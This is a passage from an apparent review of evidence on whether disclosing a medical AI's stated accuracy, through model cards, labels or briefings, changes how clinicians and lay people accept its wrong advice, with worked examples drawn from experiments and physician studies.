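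Low readership among clinicians is also weaker evidence against the cards than it seems. In guidance on the old rule, ONC (2024) noted that hospitals could restrict access to source attributes to a select group of users, so some clinicians may never have had a card to open. Even if every clinician had ignored the cards, the cards might still have helped patients by leading a procurement team to reject an unreliable AI. Rejecting the tool prevents all of its wrong advice without anyone having to get better at spotting it.

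The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains an example model card and an example public device summary that includes a model card. The draft is marked as not for implementation, and its recommendations would not bind manufacturers even in final form. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had put the final version on its "B-list" for fiscal year 2026, to be finished only if resources allowed. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is again among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper, not a rule, asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

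### The model facts label

The idea of a short label for clinicians is older than these rules. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label, modelled on the information that comes with food and medicines. It lists a model's validation results alongside directions and warnings, so that front-line clinicians know when to use the model's output and when not to.

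A warning on such a label can help clinicians identify risky cases, which an accuracy figure alone cannot do. For example, a radiologist who reads that the developer never tested the AI on patients with breast implants can recognise those patients and rely less on the AI for them. This helps only to the extent that the developer knows where the AI fails and the warning describes a feature the radiologist can see.

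Sendak and colleagues proposed a design but did not test whether clinicians understand it or make better decisions with it. Later work has mostly added requirements. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, a proposal from August 2026, asks developers to summarise any clinical testing and to state if their product has no research basis. Such a statement would at least stop readers from assuming that a product with no reported figure performs well.

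*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports interviews with clinicians and AI experts about what such information should look like. Participants warned that clinicians may ignore or misunderstand even essential information if it is hard to access or badly structured. They wanted it inside the software, in familiar statistical terms such as false positives instead of developers' jargon. They also wanted presentations and practice sessions to reinforce it, and one clinician thought doctors would remember a presentation better if they could use the model the same day. The interviews collected opinions about what would help and did not measure whether a better label changes how anyone responds to wrong advice.

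### Using a figure from elsewhere

A clinician can first check how far the figure could be off by chance. If an AI was right on 90 of 100 test cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. With 900 of 1,000, it runs from 88% to 92%. The interval covers only chance variation among patients like those in the test, so even a very large test set can give a precise figure for patients unlike the clinician's own.

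A clinician can compare the patients' age and symptoms, the scanner, the cut-off and the reference standard used in the test with those in her own clinic. If sensitivity and specificity seem likely to carry over, she can combine them with her local prevalence to estimate how many positive and negative results will be wrong. She can't do this calculation if the developer gives only an overall accuracy.

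A wrong figure can cost more than the AI could have added. Take the earlier radiologist who is right on 95% of clear scans and 65% of murky ones. The first row of the table repeats her result when the stated figure holds in her clinic, and the other two show what happens when it does not:

| Stated accuracy | Accuracy in her clinic | What she does | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | defers on murky scans | 92.5% |
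| 97% | 90% | defers on every scan | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | defers on murky scans | 77.5% |

In the last row, she would have done better to ignore the AI, since she reads 80% of scans correctly on her own. She uses the stated accuracy sensibly but relies on the AI too much because that figure is wrong for her clinic.

A hospital can check the disclosed figure on its own patients, but it may need years of scans and follow-up to learn that the AI misses too many cancers. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 screening scans include only 10 cancers. An AI with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch six or fewer of them about 12% of the time, so a result of six out of ten is weak evidence that it performs worse than disclosed. If its specificity is 92.5%, the same scans produce about 74 false alarms, so the hospital can find out within months that the AI raises too many.

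Records of how often staff reverse an AI's output are quicker to collect. Nonalgorithmic describes one from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the share to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of what the AI had not approved. These decisions were about payment, not diagnosis, and a reversal shows only that a reviewer disagreed with the AI. In a diagnostic setting, such a record would also omit the errors that clinicians accepted.

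## How lay people respond to a stated accuracy figure

An accuracy figure helps a clinician only if she responds to it sensibly, even if the figure holds at her own hospital. Much of the research on how people respond comes from experiments with lay people. In the experiments below, participants made their decisions without learning whether the AI had been right, so they could rely only on the figure and their own view of each case.

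### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI trained on similar reviews classified 87% of them correctly. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

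Participants without any help were right on 51% of the reviews, about the same as chance. Those who saw the AI's verdict were right on 62%, and those who also read that the AI had "an accuracy of approximately 87%" were right on 75%. Since the AI was right far more often than they were, agreeing with it more often was bound to raise their scores.

Lai and Tan then told other groups that the same AI was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. They measured trust as the fraction of cases in which participants agreed with the AI, and it fell only slightly as the stated accuracy dropped. Even participants who were told 50% agreed with the AI significantly more often than those who saw no figure, although 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than chance.

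The rule derived earlier partly explains these results. Under that rule, someone who is right 51% of the time should follow any more accurate AI on every review, whether its accuracy is 60% or 87%, so participants who knew how poor they were at the task had little reason to treat those two figures differently. But the rule cannot explain the 50% result, because learning that an AI is no better than chance is no reason to follow it more than an AI of unknown accuracy.

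Lai and Tan report agreement separately for right and wrong verdicts only for participants who were told the AI's true accuracy, 87%. These participants agreed with right verdicts significantly more often than with wrong ones. Their overall agreement was similar to the 78.7% in another group. Someone who agreed with a random 79% of the verdicts would have been right on about 71% of the reviews. The participants were right on 75%, which suggests that they were slightly selective about which verdicts they agreed with.

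Without the figure, the difference between right and wrong verdicts was in the same direction but was not significant. Lai and Tan did not test whether the two groups differed, so their results do not show that the figure made people more selective. It is also unknown how many extra wrong verdicts people accepted after reading "50%".

### Matching faces

In a face-matching task, participants decide whether two photographs show the same person. The task is somewhat closer to radiology because participants can inspect the images themselves and are usually right without help.

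Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 students 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. The students worked alone in one block and saw an AI's verdicts in the other three, with its accuracy stated as 95%, 70% or "unknown". The AI was the same in all three and was right on about 93% of the pairs.

Compared with working alone, the students did significantly better when the stated accuracy was 95% or unknown, but not when it was 70% (p = 0.056). The three conditions with AI did not differ significantly from one another in overall performance. The odds ratios in the researchers' statistical model translate into the following estimates of how often a typical student judged a typical pair correctly:

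| Stated accuracy | Correct answers when the AI was right | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

With the lower accuracy figure, students were about one percentage point less accurate when the AI was right and six or seven points more accurate when it was wrong. This would be expected if they became more reluctant to follow the AI on every pair, without getting better at spotting its errors. Because the AI was right so often, the two effects nearly cancel out. Over 1,000 pairs, they would lose about 9 correct answers where the AI was right and gain about 5 where it was wrong.

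These differences are only tendencies. After correction for multiple comparisons, the 95% and 70% conditions did not differ significantly for right verdicts (p = 0.066) or wrong ones (p = 0.191). In the model, the lower figure had a significantly different effect on right and wrong verdicts (p = 0.019), but Kokje and colleagues write in their discussion that they found no such interaction.

The researchers conclude that revealing an AI's accuracy has no advantage, but their experiment is too small to settle that. Only 14 pairs came with a wrong verdict, so each student saw three or four wrong verdicts under each accuracy figure. The researchers also chose their sample size to detect a medium to large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

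Earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, used true accuracy figures. Online participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with an AI's verdicts. The AI was right on 92.9% of the pairs for some participants and 54.8% for others, while a control group had no AI. The 136 people in one experiment knew the exact figure, while the 148 in the other knew only that the AI would be right on "most" pairs.

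| AI's true accuracy | What participants knew | Their accuracy alone | Their accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | The exact figure | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | The exact figure | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Knowing the figure made no significant difference. Carragher and Hancock had expected people who did not know it to rely too little on the good AI and too much on the poor one. When neither happened, they suggested that participants can gauge an AI's accuracy to some degree, perhaps by noticing when it errs on pairs they find easy.

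The results could also arise if participants never considered the AI's accuracy. Suppose a participant is right on 55% of the hardest fifth of pairs and 80% of the rest, which makes 75% overall. If she follows the AI only on the hardest fifth, and each AI does as well on hard pairs as on easy ones, the good AI raises her accuracy to about 83% and the poor one leaves it at 75%. These numbers are close to the results in the table, and she would do the same whether or not she knew the AI's accuracy.

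Other evidence suggests that people are poor at judging an AI's accuracy without feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants discussed questions with an AI adviser. Unless participants learned the correct answers, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them just as well as one that had always been right. People matching faces may do better because they can see for themselves that some of the AI's verdicts are wrong.

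Carragher and Hancock separate right from wrong AI verdicts in an experiment where 53 participants knew that their AI was right on 97.6% of pairs of photographs, but not in the two experiments that compare known with unknown accuracy. With the AI's help, participants' accuracy rose from 75% to 83%. They could have reached 97.6% by copying it, so they must have overruled many right verdicts. They also accepted wrong ones. On the few pairs that the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell by an average of 5 percentage points when the photographs showed the same person and 15 points when they showed different people.

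In another experiment, participants knew that the AI was right on 90.5% of pairs. For one group, the researchers placed the AI's errors on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people had judged correctly without advice. Participants still judged those pairs less accurately when the AI gave the wrong verdict. Everyone who received advice in these last two experiments knew the accuracy figure, so the results cannot show whether knowing it made people more or less likely to accept the AI's errors.

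### Correcting a political claim

People who want the AI to be wrong may use an accuracy figure differently from people matching faces, who have no stake in the answer. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, showed 1,072 American adults a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. An AI fact-checker then stated that gun ownership had not changed. After reading this correction, participants learned that the fact-checker was either 97% or 67% accurate.

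The higher figure made the fact-checker seem more reliable, with an average rating of 4.99 out of 7 against 4.53. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small for a gap of 30 percentage points in stated accuracy, or an elevenfold difference in error rate. To try to strengthen the effect, the researchers told some participants that the better system was "industry-leading" or that the worse one was a "prototype". These descriptions did not significantly change the reliability ratings.

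The figure also affected what people believed. Participants who read "97%" believed the false claim about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, than those who read "67%". Supporters of gun control, whose views the claim favoured, tended to keep believing it after the correction, especially when the stated accuracy was 67%. Amaddio and colleagues think people used the low figure as a reason to dismiss a correction they disliked.

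In this experiment, a high accuracy figure made people less likely to reject correct advice. But the experiment included only one piece of advice, which was correct, so it could not test whether a high figure would also persuade people to give up a true belief after a wrong fact-check.

### Why even a low figure can raise trust

One explanation for the result with hotel reviews is that any stated accuracy figure, high or low, makes an AI seem more credible. People may take the figure as a sign that somebody has tested the system, or it may make the verdict look more technical.

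Lai and Tan showed one group the AI's verdict without any accuracy figure, but with ten words of the review highlighted at random. The highlights were useless for judging the review or the AI, yet they raised agreement with the AI significantly, to 73.4%. Highlighting the words that had mattered most to the AI raised it further, to 78.7%. Participants therefore got something from the real highlights, but a large part of the increase did not depend on which words were highlighted.

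Participants also seem not to have thought much about what "50%" meant. When Lai and Tan added that the AI was correct "5 out of 10 times", agreement with the AI fell by about 10% and no longer differed significantly from agreement when no figure was given. If participants had already understood 50% as chance performance, the added words should have made little difference.

The 50% result is hard to explain as a reasonable change in people's expectations. Even without a figure, people expect an AI to be of some use. In a separate study, Amaddio and colleagues asked 302 adults how accurate an AI fact-checker would be, and the average guess was 70%, though individual guesses varied widely. If the participants judging hotel reviews expected something similar, reading "50%" should have made them trust the AI less. A fact-checker is a different tool, though, so they may have expected lower accuracy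 from the AI they used.

If an accuracy figure works mainly by adding credibility, it should matter less when the screen already shows other supporting detail. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this with the same kind of hotel reviews. All participants first received training in recognising fake reviews. One group of 80 then saw the AI's verdict, highlighted words and written guidelines, and another 80 saw all of this plus a statement that the AI was approximately 86% accurate. The second group was not significantly more accurate. This fits the credibility explanation, although participants may also have relied less on the figure because the training had taught them something about the task.

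The face-matching experiments may not count against the explanation, even though people did about as well without a figure as with one, because neither experiment had a condition in which accuracy went unmentioned. Carragher and Hancock told the comparison group that the AI was right on "most" pairs, which is itself a favourable statement about accuracy. In the experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the same students saw "unknown" in one block and percentages in others, so the percentages could have affected how they saw the unknown system. People may also need a sign of credibility less when they can compare two faces themselves than when they can only guess whether a review is fake.

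The experiments offer little support for the idea that the effects were weak because people notice only large differences in accuracy, since the differences tested were already large. Lowering the stated figure by 37 percentage points had a small effect on trust in the hotel-review experiment, and lowering it by 25 points had no clear effect on face matching. However, in the simulated rifle task described earlier, participants who knew the device's reliability adjusted their threshold more appropriately, and Yin and colleagues found that stated accuracy affected how far lay people followed a model. None of the hotel-review, face-matching or fact-checking experiments compared figures as close as 90% and 95%, so they cannot show how small a difference people would notice.

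People may also compare the AI's accuracy with an inflated estimate of their own. Someone who is right 75% of the time but believes she is right 95% of the time would see no reason to defer to an AI that is 93% accurate. This could explain why participants who knew the AI was right on 97.6% of face pairs still overruled it so often. Carragher and Hancock cite research showing that people are only moderately good at judging their own ability to identify faces, but they did not test whether this affected how much participants relied on the AI.

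The hotel-review data do not support this explanation. After the task, Lai and Tan asked participants to choose the range that contained their own score out of 20. About 42% chose correctly, 40% guessed too low and only 18% guessed too high. Many of them had already received help from the AI by then, so their answers do not measure how accurate they thought they were when they first saw its accuracy figure. Researchers could test the explanation better by having people estimate their own accuracy before seeing the AI's figure, then checking whether those with the highest estimates ignore it most.

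Credibility has the most direct support of these explanations, but almost all of that support comes from one task in which people could do little better than guess.

### How close these tasks are to diagnosis

A radiologist reading a scan has much more evidence than someone judging a hotel review. She has a reason to overrule the AI when she sees that it has missed something, so a stated accuracy figure might influence her mainly on unclear scans. Face matching is a better comparison, but half the pairs in these experiments showed different people, whereas in screening only about one patient in a hundred may have the disease. A clinician is also unlikely to have a political reason to reject a diagnosis, though she may be reluctant to give up one she has already made.

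In all of these experiments, participants saw the AI's verdict before giving their own answer, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from the results. The nearest available substitute is the split between right and wrong verdicts in the face-matching data, but it doesn't separate cases in which a student gave up a correct answer from those in which she would have been wrong anyway.

The stakes were also low, since the students matching faces received course credit however well they did. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who earned money for correct answers relied on the AI less and overrode it more often than those who did not, but they still deferred to it a great deal. Clinicians have stronger reasons to be careful than a small payment, so they may accept fewer of an AI's wrong verdicts than these participants did, though they might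 also override more of its correct ones.

Expertise could matter more than stakes. Research that Carragher and Hancock cite found that passport officers match unfamiliar faces no better on average than untrained people, so results from lay participants may apply fairly well to those officers. Radiologists, however, read scans far better than lay people do, so they have more evidence of their own to weigh against an AI's diagnosis and better grounds for ignoring an accuracy figure that seems too high or too low.

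## How clinicians respond to a stated accuracy figure

Radiologists may have better grounds than lay people for ignoring an accuracy figure, but hardly anyone has tested whether they do. No published study in radiology, pathology or dermatology appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to see different accuracy figures for the same AI and then measured how much of its wrong advice they accepted. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, assumes that an AI's errors influence radiologists more when they believe the AI is more accurate, which is plausible but was not tested in the study. The nearest evidence comes from primary care.

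### The same figures under two labels

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, ran a survey experiment with 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. For each of six invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, the physicians estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and estimated again. One group saw results from an AI tool, and the other saw results from a dipstick, a urine test strip that Danish physicians know well. Both groups read that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, roughly how the dipstick performs in Danish practice.

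The dipstick moved physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. The two groups would have responded in the same way if they had gone by the stated accuracy figures alone. Much of the gap came from physicians who ignored the AI almost completely. About 34% of the AI group changed their estimate by less than three points for at least four of the six patients, compared with 7% of the dipstick group.

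Before the experiment, many of the physicians underestimated the dipstick's accuracy. The AI should have looked like an improvement to them, yet they also responded to it less than to the dipstick. This counts against one possible explanation, that the AI may have seemed like a poor tool because it was described as using the patient's medical history as well as the dipstick result but was no better than a dipstick.

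The physicians' written comments suggest that the figures mattered to some of them. Those who mentioned the AI's accuracy, or the extra data it used, were more likely to act on its results, while those who expressed scepticism or complained that they could not see how it worked were less likely to. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet", and a higher accuracy figure may have little effect on physicians with that view.

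The AI label does not always reduce reliance. It made no significant difference to diagnoses in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI rather than a radiologist. Both experiments compared an AI with a human adviser, whereas the Danish physicians were comparing an AI with a test they had used for years.

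### How the Danish physicians compared with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a starting estimate with a test result. It works with odds, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a result is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. With the stated figures, it is:

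- for a positive result, sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.8/0.4 = 2
- for a negative result, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.2/0.6 = 1/3

A physician who puts the chance of infection at 50% before the test should raise her estimate to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one. The negative result should change her estimate more, because this test misses few infections but raises many false alarms.

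Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight physicians gave to each result, as a power to which they raised the likelihood ratio. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a weight of 0 means ignoring the result. The table converts their estimates into probabilities for a physician who starts at 50%:

| | Weight on a positive result | Probability after it | Weight on a negative result | Probability after it |
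|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 67% | 1 | 25% |
| Dipstick, all physicians | 1.07 | 68% | 1.12 | 23% |
| AI, all physicians | 0.87 | 65% | 0.55 | 35% |
| AI, without those who ignored it | 1.26 | 71% | 0.77 | 30% |

Physicians weighted the dipstick result almost exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. They gave a positive AI result a weight of 0.87, which does not differ significantly from the prescribed weight of 1. But they gave a negative AI result only about half the prescribed weight, and even those who used the AI gave its negative results too little weight.

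Physicians shifted their estimates about equally far after positive and negative AI results, as if both were equally informative. Huang and colleagues think this is because medical students learn that a negative result from a highly sensitive test helps rule out a disease, but learn to apply this rule to the dipstick in particular. Nobody had taught the physicians to apply it to the AI, and reading "80%" and "60%" did not prompt them to do so. Fear of missing an infection could also make physicians discount a negative result, but the researchers consider this less likely because the fear would have to be just strong enough to make the two shifts equal.

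The error affected treatment. Among physicians who had intended to prescribe antibiotics, a negative AI result was 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds than a negative dipstick result (p = 0.037).

In three further cases, every physician saw both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. Some read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. Others read that the AI had not used it. The two groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount, although under Bayes' rule the changes should have differed by about 7 percentage points. This double counting, described earlier, happened even though every decision screen included a reminder of the overlap. In one comparison, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result roughly doubled the rate of antibiotic prescriptions from 8%.

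### A higher figure for some of the physicians

These extra cases also come closest to testing how clinicians respond to different accuracy figures. Physicians who had already used the AI saw it again with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. Those who had used only the dipstick saw an AI with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%.

Physicians changed their estimates more when the stated figures were higher. Where the AI had already used the dipstick, estimates after positive results were 36 points higher than after negative ones with the lower figures, and 49 points higher with the higher figures. For a physician who starts at 50%, Bayes' rule gives gaps of 42 and 62.5 points, so the gap should have grown by about half. It grew by 38%, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that physicians paid attention to the figures.

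The comparison is confounded, though, because the two groups had seen different tests in the first six cases and the second group's dipstick also had a higher stated accuracy. Physicians took the dipstick into account even when it was redundant, so it may explain part of the larger change.

The experiment also cannot show whether a higher stated accuracy makes physicians accept more wrong advice. It used invented patients and randomly assigned each result as positive or negative, so no result was right or wrong. Physicians who shift their judgments further after every result will be more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

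### Five more sentences about the tool

Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, varied how much physicians knew about an AI. They gave 420 American family and internal medicine physicians a short story about a patient and a fictional tool called MedAssist, which advised either for or against treatment. Some physicians read five sentences about how the hospital used the tool, how to use it and which patient records it drew on. Others read ten sentences, which also covered:

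- where the AI had been developed and trained;
- the data used to train it;
- its AUC.

The longer description had no significant effect on how confident physicians were in their decisions, how much they thought the tool had added to that confidence, or whether they thought it had improved care. The largest difference was in agreement with "I am confident in this decision", which was 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.072). Physicians who had used or knew about AI did not respond to the extra information differently from the rest.

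This is weak evidence that accuracy figures make no difference. The AUC came with two other pieces of information, and one of the three could have raised confidence while another lowered it. The AUC also does not show how many recommendations will be wrong. The outcomes were mostly ratings, and because the stories had no correct answer, Kim and colleagues could not measure whether physicians followed bad advice. They collected the data between May 2023 and January 2024, when only 19% of the participants had used AI in their clinical work.

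In an earlier study of patients, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that a slightly more detailed description made people more comfortable with an AI used in their care. They suggest that physicians, who already face many alerts and records, may pay little attention to a few extra sentences.

### Doctors who had to estimate accuracy themselves

A hospital could also leave out the figure and ask doctors to judge the AI's reliability case by case. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this with 20 physicians in Japan in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. Each physician read 20 real patients' medical histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and gave up to three diagnoses of their own. The AI's list included the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to judge, for each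 case, whether the list included the correct diagnosis.

The physicians who judged the lists were no more accurate than the other group. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Their judgments show a strong tendency to trust the AI:

| | Lists with the correct diagnosis | Lists without it |
|---|---|---|
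| Physician thought the diagnosis was there | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was not | 13 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The physicians who judged each list could somewhat tell good lists from bad ones, trusting 87% of the good lists and 64% of the bad. But they trusted about three quarters of all lists when only half were good. Afterwards, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%. Sakamoto and colleagues had found the correct diagnosis on 45% of the lists in the larger set from which they drew the cases, and describe the overestimate as approximately 30%. The physicians who had not judged each list estimated 45%, but with ten people in each group this difference was not significant either.

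An accuracy figure might have corrected the overestimate. Suppose the physicians had known that half of the lists were good and had moved to a neutral threshold, but had been no better at telling good lists from bad. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, they would have trusted 65% of the good lists, down 22 percentage points, and 35% of the bad ones, down 29 points. They would have been right in 65% of their judgments instead of 61.5%.

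Physicians made more correct diagnoses when they had correctly judged whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis (54.5%) than when they had not (20.8%). Sakamoto and colleagues take this to suggest that better judgments of the AI could improve diagnosis. However, correct diagnoses could equally explain the better judgments, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can check whether it is on the list.

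In their next trial, the researchers plan to tell physicians the AI's accuracy beforehand and alert them when they seem to trust it too much or too little. The researchers estimate they will need about 158 participants.

### A briefing on sensitivity

In January 2025, a public clinic in Singapore began using an AI called Lunit INSIGHT CXR to sort chest X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal". Doctors could act on a "normal" result without waiting for the radiologist, who still reported on every X-ray by the next day. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of the clinic's doctors, individually or in groups.

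Several clinicians wanted performance figures before they would trust the AI. One asked for its sensitivity and specificity and the reference standard used to measure them, as she would for any other test. Another recalled learning at a briefing that the sensitivity was quite high, which gave her "mental reassurance" that an X-ray was probably normal when the AI classified it as normal. Physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also wanted to see error rates and negative predictive values before using an AI.

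The reassured doctor was using the rule that the Danish physicians failed to apply to their AI. But high sensitivity alone did not tell her how many "normal" results are wrong, because that also depends on specificity and on how many of the clinic's X-rays show an abnormality. In a local validation before the launch, the AI had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. If both hold in the clinic, the results would be:

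| X-rays with an abnormality | X-rays the AI marks "abnormal" | "Normal" results that are wrong (FOR) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 61% | 8.7% |
| 64% | 70% | 14% |

The middle row matches the validation's negative predictive value of 91.3%, so about half of the X-rays in the validation must have been abnormal. In the clinic, the AI marked 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) as abnormal between May and July 2025. Either nearly two thirds of the 587 really were abnormal, in which case about one "normal" result in seven was wrong, or the AI raised more false alarms than in the validation. A doctor who remembers only that sensitivity was high cannot tell which of these happened.

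The doctors were more cautious about "abnormal" results. Some said the AI tended to overcall, and they preferred to wait for the radiologist. This caution is sensible with an AI that has high sensitivity and lower specificity, and the doctors seem to have learned it at least partly from using the system. The interviews do not show whether the reassured doctor checked "normal" X-rays less carefully or missed more disease.

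### Radiologists who all knew how well the AI performed

If knowing an AI's performance were enough to protect clinicians from its weak points, well-informed radiologists should do at least as well with the AI as without it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists far more information than a single accuracy figure. Before starting, they all saw how the AI had performed on various chest conditions and how it compared with radiologists in earlier research. They also saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

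The radiologists then read X-rays with and without the AI, which gave a probability for each condition. With the AI, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Their diagnoses did not improve on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

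Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI improved radiologists' accuracy when it gave a condition a probability near zero and reduced it when the probability was in the middle range. Radiologists also became more accurate on scans they had been unsure about without the AI, because they moved towards its answer, as the rule derived earlier predicts, but less accurate where they had been confident that a condition was absent, because they moved away from good answers of their own.

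Agarwal and colleagues attribute the results to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. In their model, radiologists who make only the first error still do better with the AI than without it, but the second error can make them do worse. A higher accuracy figure might correct the first error by leading radiologists to give the AI more weight, but they could not learn from it how much of the AI's information they already had.

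The experiment shows that harm can persist after thorough disclosure. Because every radiologist saw the performance figures, it cannot show whether the figures helped or hurt their performance.

General warnings about AI did not significantly reduce errors in the one experiment that compared them. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) had 92 radiologists rate each breast in 15 mammograms, with AI suggestions that were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. Some radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, and the rest watched none. Errors did not differ significantly between these groups. Overall, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

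The videos covered medical AI in general and gave no error rate for this system. The radiologists were also split into seven groups of about 13, three of which tested explanations instead of videos, so only a very large effect would have been detectable.

### What a direct test would take

The table ranks these studies roughly by how directly they test disclosure, starting with the most direct:

| Study | What clinicians knew about the AI's accuracy | What differed between groups | Acceptance of wrong advice |
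|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, last three cases | Sensitivity and specificity of 80% and 60%, or 90% and 70% | The figures, but also earlier experience and the dipstick's accuracy | Not measurable |
| Kim and colleagues | The AUC or nothing | The AUC and two other kinds of information | Not measurable |
| Huang and colleagues, first six cases | Sensitivity of 80%, specificity of 60% | AI or dipstick label | Not measurable |
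| Agarwal and colleagues | Detailed performance figures and examples | AI and clinical history shown or not | Harm measured by how certain the AI was |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | No figure | General videos about AI | Measured |
| Sakamoto and colleagues | No figure | A request to judge each list | Trust in wrong lists measured in one group |
| Kuang and colleagues | Sensitivity, from a briefing | Nothing, as these were interviews | Not measured |

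None of the studies in the table both cleanly compares accuracy figures and counts how often clinicians accepted wrong advice, although researchers elsewhere have used most of the parts of such a test. Berger and colleagues describe a 2022 skin cancer experiment in which 37 dermatologists gave a first answer, saw advice and answered again. The researchers randomly labelled the advice as coming from an AI or from other dermatologists. The AI was 83% accurate. Replacing the two labels with two accuracy figures would have made the experiment very close to the missing test.

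*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counts the cases in which a pathologist was right without AI but adopted the AI's wrong prediction after seeing it. These cases lower relative self-reliance (RSR). However, the trial compared reading with and without AI, and did not compare different accuracy figures.

Clinicians sometimes reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without seeing its suggestion, so counting every match as reliance would exaggerate the AI's influence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, while physicians who could not see the suggestion did so in 19 of 47.

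Sample size is probably a bigger obstacle than study design. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in RSR from 65% to 75% due to disclosure, at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 325 decisions per group in which the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, only 48 of 736 decisions met this condition. At that rate, each group would need about 5,000 decisions, or more than 300 physicians answering 16 questions each. The actual number would be higher because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar.

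Adding AI errors to the test set would reduce the number, but researchers would have to state an accuracy that is either lower than a real product's or false for the cases shown. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast imaging experiment in which researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations without telling the radiologists.

### Expertise

Until someone runs such a test, predictions about clinicians depend on how they differ from the lay people in earlier experiments. Expertise seems to protect somewhat against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Jackson and colleagues also found studies in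 which experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

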